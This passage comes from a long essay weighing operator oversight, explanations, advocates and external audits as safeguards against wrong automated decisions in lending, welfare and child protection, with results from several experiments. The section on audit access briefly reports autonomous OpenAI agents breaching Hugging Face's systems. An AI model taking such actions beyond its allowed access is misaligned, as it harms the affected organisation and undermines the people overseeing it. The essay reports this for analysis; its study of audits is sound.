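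This leads Ji to criticise recourse for starting too late. The bank might tell our applicant how to qualify for the loan, but it assumes she should want this loan. Ji also wants institutions to repair the alternatives their systems close off. If the flat has gone by the time the bank corrects her file, a new decision on the old application doesn't restore what she lost.

Ji identifies a real gap, but bases the claim about the research on a short selection of works, not a systematic survey. Ji also acknowledges that research on recourse does treat affected people as able to respond. Putting the affected person's interests at the centre doesn't settle who should have the explanation, because the loan officer may still be best placed to save the flat.

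### Who can carry the burden

The most serious objection to this design is that it gives work to the people least able to do it. Huang and Grote observe that developers and institutions have to show a model is reliable, but the affected person has to detect the error in her own case. Dirutigliano and Baldini add that access to data doesn't help people who lack the means to interpret it. Ji notes that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides and suffer more when things go wrong. A confident accountant might overturn a wrong decision in a week, while a claimant who is ill and behind on rent may not even open the letter. The agency can then say that she had every chance to object.

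Vredenburgh replies that people shouldn't have to do this alone. They have other things to do with their lives, so the right to explanation should come with free experts and advocates. Her example is an Indiana pilot programme that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign. Before automation, claimants got their understanding from an operator, the caseworker, so the two designs can support each other if operators have time to take claimants' calls.

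Legal representation can matter more than an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh uses the case to argue that evidence is not enough, since most people with the same score but no lawyer in the family would not have known that anything was wrong. But Behm never received an explanation, and his father could act without one, so the case supports providing free lawyers at least as strongly as it supports providing explanations.

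An advocate also sees more than one case. One rejected applicant can't tell whether a personality test shuts out people with bipolar disorder, but an adviser with thirty such clients might suspect it. Vredenburgh suggests that free experts could pool this kind of information. Stewart proposes that licensed representatives handle access to evidence in high-risk areas, which would also make it easier to protect confidential details.

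The effect could be large. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 1,000 claims, one claimant in ten appeals, and half of the appeals succeed. The agency corrects 50 decisions. If advocates raised the appeal rate to three in ten and the success rate to 80%, it would correct 240. To match that, caseworkers would have to catch 24% of the errors instead of 5%.

Public money for advocates is limited, and Vredenburgh would give human help first to people facing serious harm, as with legal aid in criminal cases. When less is at stake, she suggests that AI systems could explain decisions so that human advisers are free to help with appeals. Neither kind of help reaches claimants who don't ask for it. An agency could refer every stopped claim to an advice service unless the claimant objects. The advisers would need to be independent of the agency, or they would have the same divided loyalties as the loan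 officer.

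## The case for relying on outside bodies instead

A loan officer and a refused applicant both look at one decision at a time, but some errors show up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. Supporters of a third design would therefore rely on auditors, regulators, courts and elected bodies, which can demand records about everyone affected by a system's decisions.

### Why one file can't reveal a group pattern

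Suppose 1,000 long-term residents and 1,000 recent immigrants apply to a bank for loans. In each group, 900 people would repay and 100 would default. The bank's scorecard gives points for a long credit history, which the immigrants have had less time to build.

| | Long-term residents | Recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, but would have repaid | 90 | 180 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 60 | 60 |
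| Total refused | 150 | 240 |
| Share of good payers refused | 10% | 20% |

This bank refuses good payers twice as often if they are immigrants, and it doesn't avoid any more defaults by doing so. Each refusal still looks reasonable on its own, because all 390 refused people scored below the cut-off and each letter can give a true reason, such as a short record.

The officer would struggle to notice this. Even if an officer somehow knew which applicants would repay, and looked at 40 of them from each group, there is about a 13% chance that they would count no more refusals among the immigrants than among the residents. With all 900 from each group, that would practically never happen. A regulator could also estimate who would have repaid, for instance by checking how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders.

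The person affected by an AI decision is no better placed than the operator to judge whether it is fair. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) questions whether information about a specific decision helps a person assess its fairness. In a 2013 study, Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names on two websites that carried Google adverts. On one site, names associated with Black people were 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. Someone who saw only one of these adverts could have thought it appeared by chance.

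An outside body can also look for a better system. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) cites the US Supreme Court's Duke Power decision, which held that a neutral-looking practice can discriminate even if nobody intends it. Under this doctrine, courts consider whether an equally effective practice would do less harm, although the US no longer applies this effects test to credit. Here, a regulator could have the provider add rent payments to the scorecard and check whether the gap shrinks.

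### Why an explanation may be the wrong remedy

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warn that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy". They compare it to online consent, where people tick a box under a privacy policy that few of them read, and the company can then treat its use of their data as legitimate. An explanation could likewise make a bank look accountable although most applicants lack the time, money or expertise to use it. Edwards and Veale add that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms typically cause harm by how they classify groups.

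Edwards and Veale also point out that people often want something other than an explanation. In the Google Spain case, Mario Costeja González wanted Google to remove a link to an old notice about a debt he had since repaid. He apparently had no interest in why the link ranked so highly. But they accept that an explanation may help someone overturn a credit refusal, so their warning applies less to our applicant than to the people in Sweeney's study.

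They argued in part that the GDPR's right to an explanation was uncertain and narrow. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment has weakened that point, but not their doubt about how many people can use the right.

Edwards and Veale would put more of the work on organisations and regulators. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must assess the impact of high-risk data processing before starting it. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. Independent bodies could also certify the software or the whole process in which people use it. Edwards and Veale's *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) asks whether the aim should be a "right to better decisions".

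These alternatives have weaknesses. Data protection authorities often lack money and technical staff, privacy seals have a poor record, and impact assessments can turn into box-ticking.

### Making agencies justify a system before they use it

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from the available research that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies assume.

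Green's other objection is that human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system and then blame its staff. This would hold even if operators improved. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people who used it, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if an agency expects staff to override a system constantly, it should improve the system or stop using it.

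Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm to flag benefit claims for fraud would first have to write a report. The agency would consider whether the use crosses a "red line", as Green thinks police facial recognition does, and then how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could take the main role in decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. They would also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

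If the agency planned to have caseworkers use the algorithm, it would have to test the two together. Researchers would run experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that people could do the oversight expected of them. If caseworkers in such a test caught only one wrong flag in ten, the agency could no longer cite their review as a safeguard. After adoption, the agency would monitor how staff used the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

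The agency would then publish the report and seek approval. A city department could go to the city council, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must do before they use surveillance technology. A state or federal agency could invite public comments and respond to them.

Some governments already do part of this. A Canadian directive introduced in 2019 requires federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). But Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and the algorithm together before deployment, or to get public approval. Levitina similarly wants impact assessments to cover the competence and performance of human reviewers.

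The main advantage of Green's proposal is that nobody has to suffer a wrong decision before someone examines the system. It could also stop a policy error, which a caseworker usually has no authority to do. However, caseworkers may perform worse with forty files waiting than they did in an experiment, so the later monitoring matters as much as the test. Democratic approval is also weak protection for unpopular people. Voters may well support a harsh system for detecting benefit fraud, in which case claimants need a court more than a council.

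### Evidence that a court or an expert can test

A court needs evidence, and Stewart proposes rights to obtain it. Stewart bases the proposal on five points at which a challenge can fail, each with its own remedy.

| Type of failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opacity | An applicant gets a rejection and no reason | A duty to explain |
| 2. Explanation without evidence | She reads "insufficient credit history" but can't check it or compare herself with others | A right to evidence, including tests with changed inputs |
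| 3. Evidence without a forum | A platform tells a user when it removed a post but offers no appeal | A compulsory appeal route |
| 4. A forum without standards | Reviewers hear appeals but can decide however they like | Published standards and a record of precedents |
| 5. Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was | Compulsory correction |

Stewart uses an invented job-screening system to show how changing inputs can provide evidence. The system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, but the employer would have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. If the employer had not kept the version of the system that rejected her, the adjudicator would presume in her favour.

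So one person can sometimes uncover a bias that affects a whole group. The method works less well on our scorecard. A refused immigrant could test a longer credit record and see her score rise, but the bank would reply that the length of a record is relevant to repayment. She would need other people's repayment records to answer that.

Stewart would also have regulators run unannounced tests, since a company might program its system to behave better when it detects a test.

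Stewart collected the 168 cases behind the proposal by searching two legal databases and reviewing about 800 initial results, and also drew on enforcement actions by US regulators and cases identified by academics, journalists and campaigners. Each case had to involve an algorithm that played a material role in a harmful decision, a formal challenge, and either a documented outcome or enough history to classify. Stewart classified all the cases alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer about access to evidence in 47. Stewart's judgments were therefore consistent, but a second person might have classified the cases differently.

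Lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases. This can't tell us how common each failure is in general, because someone who never learns why an employer rejected her will rarely sue. But the cases do suggest that it matters who brings the challenge. Government agencies had at least partial access to evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, compared with 23 of 32 for people with private lawyers or none. (The totals differ slightly between Stewart's tables.)

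Evidence also can't make up for a law that protects the defendant. Stewart counts six cases against online platforms that failed despite full access to evidence. In most of them, Section 230, a US law, shielded the platforms from liability.

### Access, money and political will

Outside bodies can't examine a system if its owner keeps them out. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

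Auditors may need less access to detect unfairness than companies fear. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between their average predictions for two groups, and trained neural networks to estimate each gap using four to 100 queries. More queries and larger networks improved the estimates more than seeing inside the models did. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from a bank's decisions without seeing its trade secrets, although it would still need repayment records to find out who was wrongly refused.

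These were simple models with artificial data, and the result assumes honest answers. When Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect a developer reporting false outputs, access to the inside of the model was decisive. Auditing is much easier when the organisation being audited cooperates. The Dutch student-grant agency gave external auditors its data and documentation, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that the auditors revealed the discriminatory impact of the agency's risk profiling.

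Outside audits also need someone to pay for them. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes inexpensive audits and assessments by small teams in the Global South. Each took place because a development bank, a development agency or a UN programme chose to fund it, not because the law required it. If the company being audited pays instead, the auditor has a reason to go easy on it.

A legal duty to audit helps only if the audit is good. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies finding that audits could comply with New York City's Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring systems, and still assess bias incompletely. The paper warns that inadequate audits can lend credibility to bad systems, and Green makes the same complaint about human oversight. Supporters of outside bodies should therefore have to show that audits work, just as Green would require agencies to show that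 oversight by operators works.

For US agencies, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes combining internal teams, external government auditors and a central office that reviews the systems with the greatest impact. Problems missed by one weak auditor would then be more likely to be caught by another reviewer. But all of them would depend on public money, so a government that wanted less scrutiny could cut their budgets.

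### What happens to the person refused today

Suppose auditors confirm that the bank refuses good payers twice as often when they are immigrants. The auditors still can't tell which 180 of the 240 refused immigrants would have repaid. As Stewart notes, an applicant can't overturn her own refusal with an average finding of "3% disparate impact". A regulator could order the bank to reassess all 240 people with a fairer scorecard, but the flat she wanted may have been sold by then.

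Auditors would probably never notice that our original applicant's file contains another customer's late payments, because one such error barely changes an average. She or the loan officer has a much better chance of finding it.

Outside bodies should therefore take over judging policies and group patterns, but they can't replace the people who correct individual decisions. Most supporters of relying on outside bodies don't claim that they can. Green rejects simply removing human oversight, and Stewart sees individual and systemic challenges as complementary, since one person's evidence can start an investigation whose findings support other people's claims.

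Complaints can also reveal patterns if someone combines them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. Breaking down its reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by demographic group could have confirmed more quickly who was most affected. A bank's records of overrides could also reveal patterns. If officers keep overriding the scorecard to approve immigrants who have paid their rent reliably, the scorecard is probably missing relevant information.

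But complaints can also mislead the regulator about which group was wrongly refused more often. Suppose 20% of the wrongly refused residents complain, but only 5% of the wrongly refused immigrants do, perhaps because they don't know how. The regulator would receive 18 justified complaints from residents and nine from immigrants, although the bank wrongly refused twice as many immigrants. The regulator would therefore also need to sample the bank's decisions itself, including ones that nobody challenged.

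## Whether operators recognise wrong decisions

Operators are useful as a safeguard only if they can tell a system's wrong outputs from its right ones. Overriding the system often isn't enough. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An officer who overrode 45% of its decisions at random would correct 45 wrong ones and spoil 405 right ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, operators improve on the system only when

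c × e > f × (1 − e)

where c is again the share of wrong decisions they correct, f is the share of right decisions they spoil, and e is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. If one decision in ten is wrong, c has to be more than nine times f. The condition is easier to meet when the system's mistakes do more damage than the operator's, for example when an agency wrongly stops somebody's only income.

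The case for operator oversight depends largely on operators recognising wrong decisions, and sceptics such as Green think they mostly don't. Experiments on operators can help settle the disagreement.

### Lenders and recruiters with a discriminatory system

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

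The researchers first needed applicants whose real behaviour they knew. They asked 528 members of the public in the two countries to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. Each person also received a loan of 100 experimental units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" systems used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality.

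Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had a fair system and 477 had a generic one. The generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a grade for every characteristic, such as two pluses for being male and two minuses for being female.

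The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grades from the fair systems influenced them no more than grades from the discriminatory ones. In the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues add that the professionals rated both kinds of system as equally fair.

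Without a system, the professionals favoured women on average. The fair systems removed this preference. According to the conference paper, the generic systems reversed it, putting women at a disadvantage. The full report is less consistent, since one passage describes only a smaller bias against men, with a reversal among male professionals. In both accounts, the generic systems pushed choices towards men.

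The generic systems made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the full report found that this shift was larger among Italian professionals than among German ones. German professionals already favoured Germans when they worked alone, and a fair system did not change that.

These overrides didn't lead to better choices. Lenders without a system got back about 109 units for every 100 they lent, roughly what they would have got by choosing at random. Lenders with the generic system got back 110, although the applicants it recommended would have repaid 120. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants.

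Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. The professionals were not automatically approving the machine's advice, but their independence did not protect people from discrimination.

Two features of the experiment made good oversight difficult. The professionals saw only facts that the system could also use, so they had no outside information that could reveal a mistake. Their pay also depended on how well an applicant performed, not on whether they treated applicants equally, so someone who knowingly followed the discriminatory system was doing what the payment rewarded. A bank that pays its staff for profitable loans creates a similar incentive. Even so, the result may reflect what the professionals wanted as much as what they could recognise.

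The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even where they had their own view of fairness. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also thought they were better than a system at judging an individual's situation. The experiment couldn't test this properly because participants saw six facts about each applicant, and Gaudeul and colleagues report that some asked for more, such as a CV. The 13 volunteers may not be typical of the other 1,398 participants.

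### Child protection workers who knew more than the algorithm

Operators did better in a US field experiment where they had information that the algorithm lacked. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied social workers in a large Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A team of about five hears what the caller alleged, looks up the family's history and agrees on what to do, usually in less than 15 minutes. The teams send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

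The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection services, and it didn't use the new allegation. The workers knew this. Their training included the example of a child with no history whose case state law requires them to investigate because the caller has clearly alleged sexual abuse.

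Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly chose which households' scores teams could see, in a trial covering 4,681 children. They then obtained statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm.

When teams could see the scores, the children's harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). If the scores made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. For comparison, children whom the authorities placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the rest. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, although the evidence for this drop alone is weaker (p = 0.068).

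The workers achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, rather than by following the scores. They investigated no more families than before, and no more children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than those whom teams without scores passed over. When teams had scores, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had none.

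When teams had a score, they wrote more often in their notes about siblings, custody and how the present situation compared with the past. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of that history. Almost all the benefits were in complex cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty.

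Would the algorithm have done as well without the workers? The researchers couldn't test this directly, because the law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. They estimated it from the children whose teams had no scores, by supposing that the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores:

- Where the team had made the same choice as this rule, they used what actually happened to the child.
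- Where the team had investigated a child whom the rule would have skipped, they assumed that skipping the child would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm.
- Where the team had skipped a child whom the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped.

With realistic values, teams that could see the scores still did better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that people and the algorithm together beat the algorithm alone therefore comes from a model, whereas a randomised trial showed that they beat people alone. The comparison is clearer for fairness, because the rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did on their own.

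The trial has other weaknesses. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of hospital visit in advance but not how to combine them, and none of the six fell by a statistically significant amount on its own at the usual 5% level. They also found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again. The trial measured what happened to children, so it doesn't show how often workers realised that a particular score was misleading. But that outcome is the one that matters most, and the workers were making real decisions.

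### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Operators may also override a system for some people and not for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc distinguished this problem from automation bias in survey experiments in the Netherlands. Gaudeul and colleagues cite those experiments as evidence that people rely on AI selectively.

In the first experiment, 605 people assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teachers' performance. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more often than the expert, as they should have if people defer to machines in particular.

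The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They didn't find it in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This increased alertness is encouraging if it lasts, but a single survey so soon after the scandal can't show whether it does.

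In the first experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert, so the result doesn't show that people check algorithms carefully. A loan officer who accepts a colleague's mistakes as readily as a computer's has no special bias towards machines, but still wrongly denies our applicant her loan.

Selective adherence can make a system's results less equal even when every override is correct. Take the bank that wrongly refused 90 long-term residents and 180 recent immigrants. Suppose its officers correct half of the residents' wrong refusals but only a quarter of the immigrants'. They correct 45 in each group, which leaves 45 residents and 135 immigrants wrongly refused. The bank now wrongly refuses immigrants three times as often as residents, up from twice as often.

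A score can also counteract a stereotype. In the Colorado trial, teams without scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children at similar risk. With scores, teams investigated both groups at about the same rate. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

People followed biased advice much more closely in a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues had 528 participants in the US choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Each list had four equally qualified men, two of them white and the other two both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The researchers added a fifth, unqualified candidate to disguise the study's purpose. Participants picked three of the five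 to interview.

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white men at equal rates. With a simulated system that was severely biased, participants picked the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time. They also followed moderately biased recommendations.

The design helps explain why this figure is so much higher than the JRC's 55%. The JRC's professionals compared people with different incomes and levels of education, and had their own opinions about what mattered. In Washington the qualified candidates were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by taking the advice. Any shortlist of three from the four also had to include two men from one group and one from the other, so a biased shortlist looked just like a fair one. A participant would have had to compare many shortlists to see the pattern. The 90% figure shows how people use advice as a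 tie-breaker. They might resist it more if it favoured a clearly weaker candidate, but recruiters often have to choose between people who look equally good on paper.

According to HCAMag, bias dropped by 13% when participants in the study first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect subconscious bias.

### Whether explaining the output helps

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two main ways designers have tried to stop people from relying too much on AI. Some methods get people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Explanations belong to the second group, and the case for informing operators depends heavily on them.

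The earlier evidence was mixed. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI support for fact-checking, summarises research in which explanations improved people's understanding of a system but also led them to rely on it too much. For instance, highlighting the words that most influenced a system's verdict seemed to do little to help people judge whether a claim was true, and could lead them to rely on demonstrably wrong advice. By contrast, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI system was unreliable.

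More recent experiments have tested explanations written in ordinary language. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among people with no previous experience of AI who received text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations were persuasive but hardly helped these people tell good advice from bad.

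*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem. Participants in its experiment received advice with or without a written explanation. The first two rows of the table give the results, and the last two apply those rates to a hypothetical system that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
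| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Wrong decisions corrected, out of 100 | 40 | 38 |
| Right decisions spoiled, out of 900 | 271 | 229 |

Explanations made people more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. The small fall from 40.0% to 37.7% could easily be chance. A researcher who counted only the total number of good decisions would conclude that explanations help, and a bank might be pleased with them, but the people the system wrongly refused would be no better off.

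The table also shows how hard it is for operators to improve on a fairly accurate system. At these rates, people would do more good than harm only if the system were wrong more than about 43% of the time, or about 40% with explanations. A trained loan officer might do considerably better, but would need to do far better to be useful with a system that is right 90% of the time.

An explanation may fail to expose an error because it can draw on the same false record as the decision. Suppose the bank's system shows the officer this explanation: "She has made several late payments and uses most of her available credit." This accurately describes how the system reached 125 points, but the late payments belong to another customer. The explanation therefore makes the refusal look better justified, and the officer needs information from somewhere else to doubt it.

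The JRC experiment suggests that explanations have limits even when they reveal the problem. The generic systems still influenced the professionals' choices, even though the professionals could see that a woman had lost marks for being a woman. But everyone who had a system saw these marks, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse without seeing them.

Explanations may work better when they contain a visible conflict. *AI Knows Best?* describes research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision if its visual and written explanations disagreed. But when the decision was correct and only the explanation was flawed, most participants tried to make sense of the flaw instead of doubting the decision. This supports flagging the weak name match right beside our applicant's late payments, because a smooth paragraph about her payment history would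 give the officer nothing to question.

### Which errors operators catch

Together, the experiments suggest that operators catch errors when they know something relevant that the system doesn't account for, and know that it doesn't. The Colorado workers, for example, had heard the allegation and knew that the score didn't include it. A loan officer who knows that the scorecard omits our applicant's rent payments is in a similar position. So operators have the best chance of catching logic errors in which the model leaves something out.

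None of these experiments tested whether operators would find false facts planted in a file, so the evidence on data errors is indirect. It isn't promising for an officer who has only the file, because the JRC's professionals saw the same facts as the system and chose no better than chance. To discover that the late payments aren't the applicant's, the officer would probably have to ask her or check the original record.

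Operators seem least useful against policy errors and group patterns. The JRC's professionals knew that a system could lead them to discriminate, and those interviewed deferred to their employers. Washington's participants couldn't see the bias in any single shortlist. Explaining individual outputs more fully wouldn't have solved either problem.

Some kinds of understanding seem to help. Grimon and Mills report that the Colorado workers knew in general what the algorithm predicted and which information it used, but were never told why a particular child's score was high or low. The county had kept the algorithm's inputs narrow, partly to emphasise that the workers' own expertise still mattered. This suggests that an officer gains more from a short list of what the system ignores than from a detailed account of each score. It also suggests that an officer would have less to add if a newer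 system, such as a language model, read the whole application, including the applicant's letter about her rent.

The evidence that more time helps operators is limited. In Colorado the benefits were concentrated in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but teams presumably spent longer on harder cases, so this doesn't show that the extra time caused the improvement. Larger teams also didn't reduce harm detectably more than smaller ones. Time probably matters mostly because operators need it to obtain and consider outside information, since rereading a false record won't show them that it is false.

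Operators need authority, but it isn't sufficient, since the professionals in the JRC experiment were free to ignore the system. That authority also has to include the power to do something useful. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, participants could reject every action on offer but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything couldn't get the drone out of trouble. A loan officer who can reject the system's recommendation but can't correct the file or contact the applicant may see just as little point in objecting.

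Operators also need to find out when they were wrong. The JRC's summary of its own experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. To include wrong refusals in that data, a bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and show loan officers whether those loans were repaid.

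Suppose a bank can afford either software that explains every score or the staff time for officers to phone applicants before refusing them. Judging by the experiments, the phone calls are the better choice, although none compared the two directly. An officer who asked our applicant whether the late payments were hers would learn something that is in neither the score nor its explanation.

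## Whether affected people can recognise and challenge wrong decisions

If our applicant gets a letter but no phone call, she has to work out for herself that something has gone wrong and then persuade the bank. Supporters of a right to explanation assume that many people can do this.

### A test with five credit card applications

Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the UK, tested the first half of that assumption with academics from the University of Warwick. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) had 8,860 UK adults judge five invented credit card applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant and treated a short financial profile as true. They then read the lender's decision and explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. The researchers warned them that the lender's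 algorithm could make errors, and paid them for correct answers.

The algorithm was a simple decision tree that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. A decision counted as wrong if it didn't match the researchers' own prediction. Three of the five decisions were wrong, and all three were refusals:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant had no debt collection accounts, but the lender's message showed one.
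- **Overreliance on one fact.** The applicant did have a debt collection account, but also earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit. The algorithm looked only at the debt collection account.
- **Failure to consider relevant facts.** The applicant earned £280,000, which the algorithm ignored. It refused the application because of a late payment, a largely unpaid balance and heavy use of a £2,000 credit limit.

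The last two are logic errors. The lender also rightly accepted one applicant and rightly refused another, who had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of a small credit limit.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The first showed all six facts available to the algorithm, where each came from and the average for past applicants. It included a warning that the algorithm didn't always consider all six facts. The second showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third added averages and sources to the second. The fourth also gave the exact rule, such as "refuse anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts", which in practice means one or more.

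The table gives the share of correct judgements among people who saw all the data, and the change in percentage points for the others. The last row gives the share who felt confident disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong.

| | All the data | Facts used | Facts used, averages and sources | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
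| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The overall score of 82% is only slightly better than the 80% someone would have scored by accepting the approval and challenging every refusal. The results for each error are more informative. Nearly everyone noticed wrong data when the lender showed it to them. Only about half objected when the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000, and fewer than a third of those who saw the rule objected.

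People who learned more about how the algorithm worked made worse judgements but felt more confident. More of them also thought they had enough information (74% to 78%, compared with 62%). A lender that chose its letter by asking customers which one they liked would therefore probably pick one that made logic errors harder to catch.

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. Wrong data may be easier to spot among fewer facts, which would explain the small gain for that error. And people who see how an algorithm decides may check whether it followed its own logic instead of asking whether the logic makes sense. The last two explanations differed only in whether they included the rule, and adding it cut the share of people who caught the overreliance on one fact from 71% to 59%, which fits the second idea. But the researchers didn't design the experiment to test either idea.

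A careful reader of the explanations could have spotted that the algorithm ignored income, because income appeared in the applicant's profile but not in the list of facts the algorithm had used. Yet fewer people objected with this clue than without it, which is especially discouraging. Listing what the algorithm had ignored might have worked better, but none of the four explanations did this.

Recognising that a decision is wrong may also not be enough. The lender in the experiment said it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many of the people who rightly challenged a decision also picked the right reason from a list. Combining the two results gives the share who did both:

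| | All the data | Facts used | Facts used, averages and sources | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 64% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| Failure to consider relevant facts | 31% | 16% | 17% | 14% |

Explaining the algorithm's workings therefore helped with wrong data more than the first table suggests, and roughly halved the share who could make the right complaint about the ignored income. (For overreliance on one fact, few people picked the official reason, but most of the others said that the algorithm had ignored something relevant, which is nearly the same complaint.)

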